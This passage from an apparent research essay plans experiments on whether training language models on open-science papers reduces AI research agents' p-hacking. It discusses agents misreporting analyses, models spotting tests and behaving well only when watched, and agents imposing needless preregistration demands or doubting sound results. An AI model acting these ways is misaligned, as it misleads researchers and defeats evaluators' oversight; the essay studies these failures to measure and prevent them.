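Suppose that models in the matched standard arm report false positives on 15% of data sets, and the researcher wants to detect a fall to 10%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, each arm needs

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. With p₁ = 0.15, p₂ = 0.10 and an average p̄ of 0.125, n is about 686. Requests for a "compelling" finding produce more false positives and so leave room for a larger fall. Detecting a change from 50% to 40% takes about 388 runs per arm.

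These runs have to use different data sets. When Liu ran the commercial agents three times on the same samples, rerunning accounted for only 26 to 46% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between the samples accounted for the rest. By that estimate, three runs on one sample provide as much information as 1.2 to 1.4 runs on separate samples. The researcher can still give every arm the same collection of data sets so that no arm gets an easier batch.

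All runs of one trained model also share its training history. Training involves chance, because a random seed determines the order of the documents and, in some stages, the starting values of new parameters. Two models trained on the same papers with different seeds can therefore behave differently. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between models in the same arm. With m runs per model, it multiplies the variance of the arm's average by the design effect,

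1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 686 runs and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 685 × 0.01, or about 7.9, so the runs give as much information as about 87 independent ones.

At a false-positive rate of 12.5%, even a correlation of 0.01 means that chance in training moves a model's underlying rate by about 3.3 percentage points (one standard deviation). The underlying rates of two models from the same arm would then differ by 5 points or more over a quarter of the time. If a researcher trains one model per arm and finds rates of 15% and 10%, they cannot tell whether the papers or chance in training caused the difference, and more runs would only measure those two models more precisely.

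The remedy is to train several models per arm. The table shows how many the experiment needs if ρ is 0.01.

| Runs per model | Models per arm | Total runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 1,050 |
| 100 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 200 | 11 | 2,200 |
| 686 | 8 | 5,488 |

Even with unlimited runs, each arm would need seven models. The calculation slightly underestimates the number needed when there are so few models, so one or two extra per arm would be safer.

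Nobody has measured how much research conduct varies by chance between training runs, and results for other abilities vary widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test, a wider spread than any effect of data or method they had measured. They calculated that detecting their largest effect would have taken about 11 models per arm, and a smaller one about 40. If the false-positive rate varied as much between runs as these scores did, ρ would be about 0.018 and the experiment would need at least 13 models per arm. But three runs give only a crude estimate of the spread.

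*PolyPythias* (2025), a set of 50 pretraining runs with models of up to 410 million parameters, is somewhat reassuring because training was highly consistent overall, with a few outliers. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly across seeds, even with the training data in the same order. The amount of variation also depends on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the variance of fine-tuned models' accuracy across five seeds was 0.07 on one language test and 18.22 on another.

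Small effects are the most vulnerable to variation between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained three models per arm. A gain of nearly two points in average benchmark scores appeared with every seed, while a smaller effect on grammar changed sign between seeds. The change in research conduct might follow either pattern, so the researcher should estimate ρ in a pilot before choosing the number of models.

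Starting every arm from the same pretrained checkpoint saves money and probably reduces the role of chance. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports finishing the last 10% of one model's training three times, on different data. Average benchmark scores ranged only from 55.5 to 55.7. But the Greek scores diverged during fine-tuning, so each model also needs its own seed in post-training. A result from this design would apply only to the shared checkpoint until someone repeated the experiment with another.

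Training would still take considerable compute. Fourteen models in each of four arms would require 56 midtraining runs, or 2.8 trillion tokens at 50 billion per run. Using runs of 10 billion tokens that included each of the 20,000 assumed papers once, for a share of 2%, would reduce the total to 560 billion. The agents' runs would be cheap by comparison, at about $2,350 for 1,400 runs if each cost the $1.68 that Miao and colleagues paid.

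### Prompt wording

A researcher who uses a single prompt might measure a reaction to its wording. Vaccaro (2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate toward it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis rule, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

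One sentence in a prompt can greatly change how often a model claims success. When Liu told GPT-6.1 Terra that timing the market was very unlikely to work, it claimed success on 34% of samples, and when Liu told it that earlier research had found a real signal, it did so on 87%. The flaw in the simulated shocks affected these data, but a correction that assumed the worst about it still left a gap of 42 points. Stated beliefs had much weaker effects in the studies of immigration and other published data sets described earlier. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse published studies, and supportive and sceptical instructions changed the share of closely reproduced effect sizes by only four percentage points. Wording may matter most when the evidence is weak, as it was in Liu's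 simulations.

The researcher should write perhaps 20 versions of each request in advance and assign them at random, in the same proportions in every arm. Some would be neutral, and others would ask for something "compelling" without saying how to find it. If the model's conduct improved with only a few of the wordings, it would have learned a much narrower habit than the reweighting is meant to produce.

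### Tests and data the model recognises

Current models can often distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models classified records of both kinds, scoring from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises a test of research conduct might be careful only during the test.

Evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being in a test changed how often it acted covertly, and another in which such remarks had little effect on its answers. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes test recognition as a blind spot of every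 behavioural measure. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

A model trained on more methodological critiques might become better at recognizing the test without becoming more careful elsewhere. These papers often describe simulations with no true effect, and recent ones describe AI agents p-hacking on such data. The developer should remove papers about testing AI agents from every arm, and the researcher should measure how often the model in each arm recognizes the test, using the same questions and records. Including data sets with real effects also helps, because a model that suspects a test then cannot assume that "no effect" is the right answer.

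Familiar data cause a similar problem. Agents sometimes recall published results, and upweighting a paper would make its results easier to recall in one arm than in another. Holtdirk and colleagues found that Opus reproduced effect sizes about as often from a paper's abstract (22%) as from its full text (24%). Recall may have contributed to this, but the model also received the published claim in both cases, which indicated what to look for.

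Liu disguised the data by removing the predictors' names, changing their scales and sometimes reversing their signs. But unnamed columns can make a task look artificial, which makes it easier for a model to recognise as a test. Simulated data about an invented job-training programme, with ordinary variable names and some messy records, would prevent recall without making the task look artificial.

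### Graders with the same blind spots

The researcher can calculate most of the outcomes without a grader's judgement, because the true effect is known, the logs contain the analyses, and each agent can enter its main conclusion and estimate in a fixed form. A grader still has to read the reports to decide what each agent disclosed, and with thousands of reports the grader will probably be another language model.

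A grader trained on similar text may rate reports too favorably when they use the vocabulary of open science. Suppose 30% of reports in each arm hide part of the search, and the grader catches 90% of the hidden searches in ordinary prose but only 75% when the report has separate headings for "planned" and "exploratory" analyses. It would record hidden searches in 27% of reports from the standard arm and 22.5% from an open-science arm that always used those headings, so the headings alone would produce an apparent improvement of 4.5 percentage points.

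Errors like these can easily change a study's conclusion. When Baumann and colleagues used language models to label texts for testing 2,361 social science hypotheses, even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of them. Statistical corrections based on a smaller set of human labels reduced false positives to the intended level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone produced fewer false positives than combining them with machine labels without correction.

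People who don't know which arm of the experiment a report came from should read a random sample of reports from every arm and compare each report with its logs. The researcher can then estimate the grader's error rate in each arm. A grader from a different family of models may make different mistakes, but it has probably trained on much of the same literature, so it can't replace the human readers.

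### What influence estimates can add

A difference between the arms would show that a class of papers changed conduct, but not which papers were responsible. Influence functions, the weight-change estimates introduced earlier, appear able to identify them. The researcher could take two versions of a report, one that discloses all ten regressions and one that mentions only the best, and rank documents by how much upweighting each one would raise the model's probability of producing the first version relative to the second.

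Few studies have checked such rankings by retraining. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without all the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They then took the questions that only the full model answered correctly and tested whether influence estimates could find those sentences. The sentences scored higher on average, but their share of the ten highest-ranked sentences ranged from 30% for one construction to as much as 86% for another, and was at most 35% for facts.

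Many of the other highly ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts about two entities, such as Paris and France, 66% of the highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of them. By analogy, the documents that favour full disclosure might include accident reports or accounting manuals as well as registered reports. Finding these could be useful, but a developer shouldn't expect the ranking to be a list of good research papers.

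The method's formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. The effect of removing one document can be smaller than the variation between training runs, and a group of documents can have an effect that none of them has alone. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that simple text search beats methods of this kind on some benchmarks and loses on others. A research habit would be harder to trace than a fact because it involves many decisions, most of which published papers leave out.

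Influence estimates are therefore best used to suggest which documents may have caused a behaviour. To show that a group of documents did cause it, the developer has to remove or replace the group and train several models again, which amounts to adding another arm to the experiment. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the ones to train it on next, so even a correct explanation of past behaviour may not identify the best papers to upweight.

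### Preregistering the experiment

This experiment offers many opportunities for p-hacking, with several arms, five outcomes, 20 wordings and a choice of graders. Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments on AI agents that covers exact model versions, full prompts, settings, rules for excluding invalid answers, and the version and instructions of any model that grades responses. Researchers would also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in the pilot. The plan for this experiment should name one main comparison (open science against matched standard) and one main outcome (the false-positive rate), and set a minimum acceptable level of detection.

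Vaccaro defends preregistration even for experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds, where some researchers see little point in it. Vaccaro argues that low cost makes a hidden search easier, and that publishing the final code does not reveal the versions someone abandoned. In this experiment, testing costs much less than training, so the temptation to run a hidden search is mostly in the tests. A large company could still train extra models and leave out the disappointing ones, so the plan should include a public list of every training run.

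A researcher could also register a plan only after finding prompts that give the desired result. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers register the complete procedure and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which nobody could have used to tune the prompts. They tested this on 20 models and two tasks with no true effect, such as detecting AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020. Settings that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 17 of 23 cases for one task and 32 of 44 for the other. When they added real effects, the next model confirmed them about as often as a second test of the same model did.

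Those rates may reflect chance more than differences between models. The second task had 100 items, a true rate of 50%, and a threshold of 53% for a false effect. If the labels were like coin tosses, 31% of results would reach that threshold by luck, and a lucky result would fail to recur 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%. This doesn't undermine the protocol, since a fresh test is meant to filter out lucky results. But a setting that reliably biases every model would pass the fresh test more often than those rates suggest.

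The reweighting experiment needs four versions of a model trained on different papers, and the next commercial model would not come in those versions. The researcher could instead develop the prompts and graders on pilot models, register the plan, and only then train the confirmatory models with new seeds. The researcher could also commit in the plan to repeating the main comparison on the next suitable open model.

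Submitting the plan as a registered report would help a null result get published, and a null result is realistic given how weakly the effects of other midtraining documents have lasted. For that result to be informative, the researcher has to define in advance what would count as no useful effect. With enough models for 80% power, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 3.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. If the two arms had equal false-positive rates, the researcher could rule out a fall of 5 points, but not one of 2 or 3.

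## Whether better habits would carry over to other fields

A simulated job-training trial is much like the studies in the upweighted papers, so a model that behaves better on it may have learned only how to analyse trials. Researchers also use agents in fields that open-science papers rarely cover. Nobody appears to have trained a model on careful research from one field and then tested how it behaved in another. The case for transfer therefore depends on how similar good practice looks across fields, and on an experiment about a very different value, compassion for animals.

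### Where the papers come from

*Registered report adoption in academic journals* grouped by field the journals that offered registered reports in July 2023. Psychology and psychiatry led, with 7% of journals offering them, and the share in experimental psychology was 34%. In social science, medicine and economics it was 1% or less, although large replication projects in all three had reported unsatisfactory success rates. Psychology journals were already the main adopters in February 2018, when Hardwicke and Ioannidis counted only 91 finished reports (*Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*).

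A journal that offers registered reports may publish very few of them. *Shedding light on functional near-infrared spectroscopy and open science practices* found only four registered reports that used this method of measuring brain activity with infrared light, although 44 of the journals that offered the format had published work with the method before. Opening a journal to every science doesn't remove the imbalance between fields. *What has Royal Society Open Science achieved in its first few years?* reports that the journal received more than 170 submissions of registered reports, most of them in psychology.

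Even in psychology, these papers are a small minority. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* searched the titles and abstracts of articles from 12 journals. The table compares that paper's counts with those from the political science and economics studies described earlier.

| Field | Open-science papers | Articles searched |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 82 registered, 1,992 replications | About 58,600 |
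| Political science | 1,098 preregistered | 39,820 with statistical inference |
| Economics | 83 registered, 44 of them with a plan | 314 on randomized trials |

These shares are not comparable. Many psychologists mention a preregistration only in the methods section, where a search of titles and abstracts misses it. The economics count covers only trials, which are the studies economists are most likely to register.

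Medicine has few registered reports but a long tradition of trial registration. *Registration in Clinical Trials* reports that the World Health Organization expects a registration to contain at least 24 items. It also reports that by April 2025 an international committee of medical editors had stopped listing the journals that follow its recommendations, because many that claimed to follow them did not. Medical papers would therefore give a model many examples of registration, but less reliable examples of researchers keeping to what they registered.

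The vocabulary also changes between fields. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) treats "preregistration" and "registered report" as synonyms. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), on natural language processing, notes that people disagree on whether preregistration includes peer review. A classifier trained on psychologists' usage would mislabel some papers in these fields, and a model could learn the term without learning which safeguards it implies.

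Some of the matching that the measurement experiment needs has already been done, but again mostly in psychology. In the doctoral thesis *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports from psychology, health and related disciplines with two similar ordinary articles. A developer could use these matches to build the open-science and matched standard arms, but would have to do the matching from scratch in chemistry or engineering.

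### Four kinds of transfer

A habit can carry over to another discipline that uses the same method. An agent that learned from psychology experiments to report every outcome might also do so in a fertilizer trial. This is probably the easiest kind of transfer, because both kinds of study assign treatments at random, measure outcomes and test for a difference, and their papers describe these steps in similar words.

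Habits are harder to transfer to fields that use different methods. An engineer comparing two algorithms may not run a hypothesis test or have any participants to exclude. The agent would have to recognise that picking the benchmark on which its algorithm wins is like picking the outcome with the smallest p-value, even though the two choices are described in very different terms.

A model may also write well about research without doing it well. In OpenAI's test of documents about AI, the effects were weak when models had to act. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who ran the study of compassion for animals, cite related work at Anthropic in which ordinary safety training made a model behave well in chat-like tests, but its misconduct continued in agentic tasks. Asking models to critique a paper from a new field therefore tests only whether better habits carry over to what they write about that field.

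The last kind of transfer is from supervised work to long autonomous work. A supervisor who sees every regression can ask about those left out of the report. An agent that works alone for several days makes hundreds of choices, including which questions to drop, and even a strong habit may lapse. If it has a 99% chance of disclosing each important choice, independently of the rest, it will disclose all of them about 90% of the time in a task with ten such choices and about 5% of the time in a task with 300. Real lapses probably cluster, which would make complete disclosure more common, but a 15-minute test is still weak evidence about a week-long project.

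### The same principle in three fields

The norm most likely to carry over to other fields is disclosing every analysis that could have produced a report's main result, though it takes a different form in each field.

| Field | What the researcher can vary | What an honest report includes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Which outcome counts as the main one | The registered outcome and the reason for any change |
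| Economics | Control variables, sample and period | Estimates from all the specifications tried |
| Machine learning | Baselines, benchmarks and settings | Every comparison, and the effort spent tuning each method |

Clinical trials and economics have documents that teach these habits directly. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, notes that the main reporting guideline for trials added a section on open science in its 2025 edition. The review also describes specification-curve analysis, which shows how an estimate varies across many defensible versions of an analysis. An agent that has run ten regressions could use this method.

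The principle alone is not enough in machine learning. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) is the review, mentioned earlier, of methods for solving fluid equations. It found that 60 of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method used a weak baseline.

A common weak baseline is a standard solver that is much more accurate than the neural network it is compared with. Researchers often use a slow, very accurate solver to generate training data, then report how much faster their less accurate network runs. The same solver would also run much faster at a coarser, less accurate setting, so the comparison can exaggerate the network's advantage. McGreivy and Hakim therefore require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time, against a standard method that is efficient for the problem. They repeated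 ten of the published comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method outperformed the neural network in seven. In the most cited article, the speed-up fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold.

The researchers behind such a result may have run only one comparison, against a slow solver, and reported it in full. An agent that had learned only to report every analysis would then find nothing to correct. To recognise the problem, it would need to know which solver is efficient. McGreivy and Hakim name a lack of such expertise among machine-learning researchers as one cause of weak baselines, and training on more psychology papers would not teach it to an agent.

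McGreivy and Hakim also found a more familiar kind of selective reporting. Three articles gave a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the results or appendix. To estimate how often researchers leave out unfavourable results, McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 favourable articles with 60 articles on a technique that specialists already know to be slower than standard solvers. In the abstract, 80% of the favourable articles mentioned speed or the amount of computation relative to standard solvers, compared with 8% of the others. Only 12% of the others mentioned either one anywhere. Some authors in the second group may have had aims other than speed, and McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that their findings are evidence of reporting bias but not proof. The pattern still resembles the missing null results in psychology.

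Several bad research practices would almost never be named in a psychology-heavy corpus. One is the leakage of test data into training, which inflates scores. McGreivy and Hakim cite a compilation by Kapoor and Narayanan that found reproducibility problems, such as leakage, in machine-learning-based science across 17 fields. Another such practice is leaving training time out of a claim about a network's speed. Psychologists do discuss weak control conditions, which are fairly similar to weak baselines, so a capable model might make the connection. A developer who doesn't want to depend on that could add critiques from each field, or write documents that explain one principle through a trial, a regression and a benchmark.

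McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports and challenge problems for machine learning. In a challenge problem, an organiser sets an unsolved task and a way to check the answers. This fixes the measure of success before anyone has a result, which is much of what preregistration achieves in psychology. A search for the word "preregistered" would miss papers on challenge problems.

### What the study of compassion for animals suggests

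Brazilek and Tidmarsh provide the best available evidence on how far a lesson spreads from documents, because they tested subjects that their documents did not mention. They trained one model on synthetic documents about compassion for animals and another on questions and answers with similar content. The first model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million, partly because the documents were longer and partly because training on conversations usually counts only the assistant's answers, which were about 74 tokens each.

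One test of transfer to people compared a model trained on the animal documents with a control trained on documents about urban density, produced in the same way. The model trained on animal documents gave answers that were more compassionate toward humans, on questions such as how to make a homeless person stop asking for money outside an office. The difference remained after later training on ordinary instructions (p = 0.007 before and 0.009 after).

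The comparison with the control also shows that later training removed much of the original gain, but evidently not all of it. The document model had scored 77% on the test of compassion for animals before that training. After about 5,000 unrelated examples, the animal model still scored 55.7%, against 44.8% for the urban-density control. The advantage that disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples was that of documents over questions and answers, with scores of 52.2% and 51.7%.

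The result makes it more plausible that research norms would transfer between neighbouring subjects, but it gives much weaker support for transfer from psychology to fluid dynamics. Compassion for animals and for people may draw on one general idea that the model had already learned, whereas using a weak baseline and switching outcomes share only an abstract structure. The models also only answered questions, so the study doesn't test transfer from what a model writes to what it does.

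The composition of the training text may matter most. Brazilek and Tidmarsh spread their documents over 40 domains, from agriculture to healthcare, while repeating the same key phrases. Open-science papers are instead concentrated in one discipline. If the variety of settings made the lesson general, training on 200 careful papers from each of ten fields might carry over better than training on 2,000 from psychology. They did not vary the number of domains, so this is a guess.

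In a separate comparison, documents that described AI assistants as compassionate had a larger effect than documents that praised concern for welfare without mentioning AI. This supports the earlier worry that papers about human researchers may not change how a model behaves.

The measurements have weaknesses. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents and graded the answers. Gemini's documents also produced higher scores (46.7%) than Grok's (37.3%) or Claude's (38.4%). Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini writes better training data for this purpose, but a grader that favours its own phrasing would produce the same pattern. They also disclose that they did not correct for making many statistical comparisons.

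### Leaving one field out

A developer can test transfer between disciplines by upweighting open-science papers from every field but one, then measuring the models' conduct in that field. If economics were left out, the models would train on careful papers from psychology, medicine and political science, then analyse economic data.

The simplest comparison is between the gain in economics and the gain in the fields that the models trained on. But fields leave different amounts of room for improvement. A model with a false-positive rate of 30% on machine-learning tasks can improve far more than one with a rate of 8% on trials. It is therefore better to add models trained on papers from all the fields, including economics, and to calculate

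T = (gain in economics without economics papers) / (gain in economics with them).

Suppose the matched standard models report an effect in 15% of economics data sets that contain none, the models trained on all fields in 10%, and those trained without economics in 12%. Then T = (15 − 12)/(15 − 10) = 0.6, so 60% of the improvement did not require economics papers. As before, the developer has to check that the detection of real effects has not also fallen.

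Every version of the model has to be trained on the same amount of open-science text. If psychology supplied 12,000 of the 20,000 assumed papers, a version trained without psychology would have only 8,000, and any worse result could come from having fewer papers. Every version, including the one trained on all fields, should then use 8,000 unique papers.

The developer also has to assign papers to fields one at a time, because the journal often doesn't identify the field. Of the 82 registered articles in the psychology count, 40 appeared in *PLoS One*, which publishes research in all sciences. The developer should remove closely related fields together. Removing psychology but keeping neuroscience would leave many papers with nearly identical designs, so T would be high without showing much transfer.

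Each field needs tasks that offer the same temptation. For economics, the agent could receive data with no true effect and many possible control variables. For machine learning, it could compare two copies of one algorithm under different names, with a choice of benchmarks and random seeds, so that any claimed winner is a false positive. Another task could give the agent a slow solver and an efficient one, to see whether it tries the efficient one before claiming a speed-up. That task would test whether better habits carry over to another method as well as to another discipline.

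Detecting partial transfer would take many more models than detecting complete transfer. In this example, complete transfer and no transfer differ by 5 percentage points, and telling them apart takes about 14 models per arm, each run 100 times. The number of models grows with the inverse square of the difference, so telling 12% from 10% takes roughly six times as many. With five fields, the experiment already has seven arms and 98 models. A developer with a limited budget could leave out one or two fields and accept a rough answer.

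Some fields have so few open-science papers that there are none to leave out of the training data, so any reweighted model can be used to test for transfer to those fields. If training on psychology and medicine papers clearly improved a model's work on fluid simulations, that would be strong evidence that better habits carry over to a different research method.

Lee proposes a cheaper study that requires no model training. A researcher would measure how much the share of published results that are positive exceeds the real success rate in several medical subfields, then check whether models' predictions are worse where the gap is larger. Subfields with more publication bias may also be harder to predict for other reasons, and the study would measure models' beliefs, not their behavior. It could still show whether models learn separate expectations for separate fields. If they do, a habit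 learned in one field would be less likely to carry over to others.

### When the habit does harm

A habit can also carry over to work where it doesn't belong. If a mathematician tries twenty approaches to a theorem and publishes the one that works, the nineteen failures do not weaken the proof, because anyone can check it without knowing how many attempts there were. An agent that insisted on a registered plan for such a proof, or attached a warning about multiple attempts, would have misunderstood why disclosure matters in statistics.

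Some failed simulation runs need to be reported, but not all. Lee contrasts a large clinical trial that finds no effect with a preliminary computation that did not converge. The trial provides evidence about a hypothesis, while the failed computation may reflect only a poor setting. Reporting every crashed run would make the useful results hard to find. But if a researcher tries 50 parameter settings before the simulation matches known data, readers need to know about the other 49. The agent has to judge whether the discarded runs would change what a reader should conclude.

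In exploratory work, the plan is supposed to change. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, explains that researchers doing a registered report can make only minor changes to the approved protocol, and need an editor's permission for them. A historian reading an archive or a chemist screening 200 compounds could not work under that rule. The chemist can instead report having screened 200 compounds and test the best one again.

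Defenders of preregistration don't ask for such rigidity. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) argues that preregistration need not stifle exploration if done properly, and the neuropsychology guide lets authors add exploratory analyses once they have the results. Qualitative researchers can preregister too, and *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* lists a resource on how to do so. The harm would come from an agent that demanded a plan for every task. *The Ulysses pact* (2025) reports interviews with 12 authors of registered reports in applied linguistics. They valued the rigour and the guarantee of publication, but even among these willing researchers, some reported a loss of autonomy and a slow process.

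A model could also learn the wrong rate of positive results. *Reexamining Statistical Significance and P-Values in Nursing Research* (2023) cites research in which the share of clinical studies with a significant positive finding fell from 57% to 8% once researchers had to preregister their main hypotheses. The rates given earlier were 44% for registered reports in psychology and 93% for preregistered articles in political science. These rates differ partly because they measure different things, but a model that used any one of them as the normal rate for honest research would be wrong about the other fields.

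The same mistake could lead a model to reject sound findings. Suppose an article shows a warning sign, such as a small sample, that is three times as common among false findings as among true ones. In a field where 47% of claims hold up, the replication rate mentioned earlier for the social and behavioural sciences, the warning sign lowers the chance that the finding is true to 23%. In a field where 90% hold up, it lowers the chance only to 75%. A model that assumed the 47% rate in the more reliable field would dismiss a finding that is probably true.

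In a small precedent for such side effects, the model trained on compassion for animals scored higher overall than its control but gave fewer practical recommendations (p = 0.005, again without correction for multiple comparisons). Tests of research conduct should therefore include tasks where caution is a mistake, such as checking a valid proof or summarising a well-established result in chemistry. The researcher would count unnecessary demands for a preregistered plan and unwarranted doubts, and compare them across the same training arms. A mathematician would notice that a request to preregister a proof makes no sense, but a chemist who trusts the agent might abandon a sound result without learning that the doubt came from the agent's training on psychology research.
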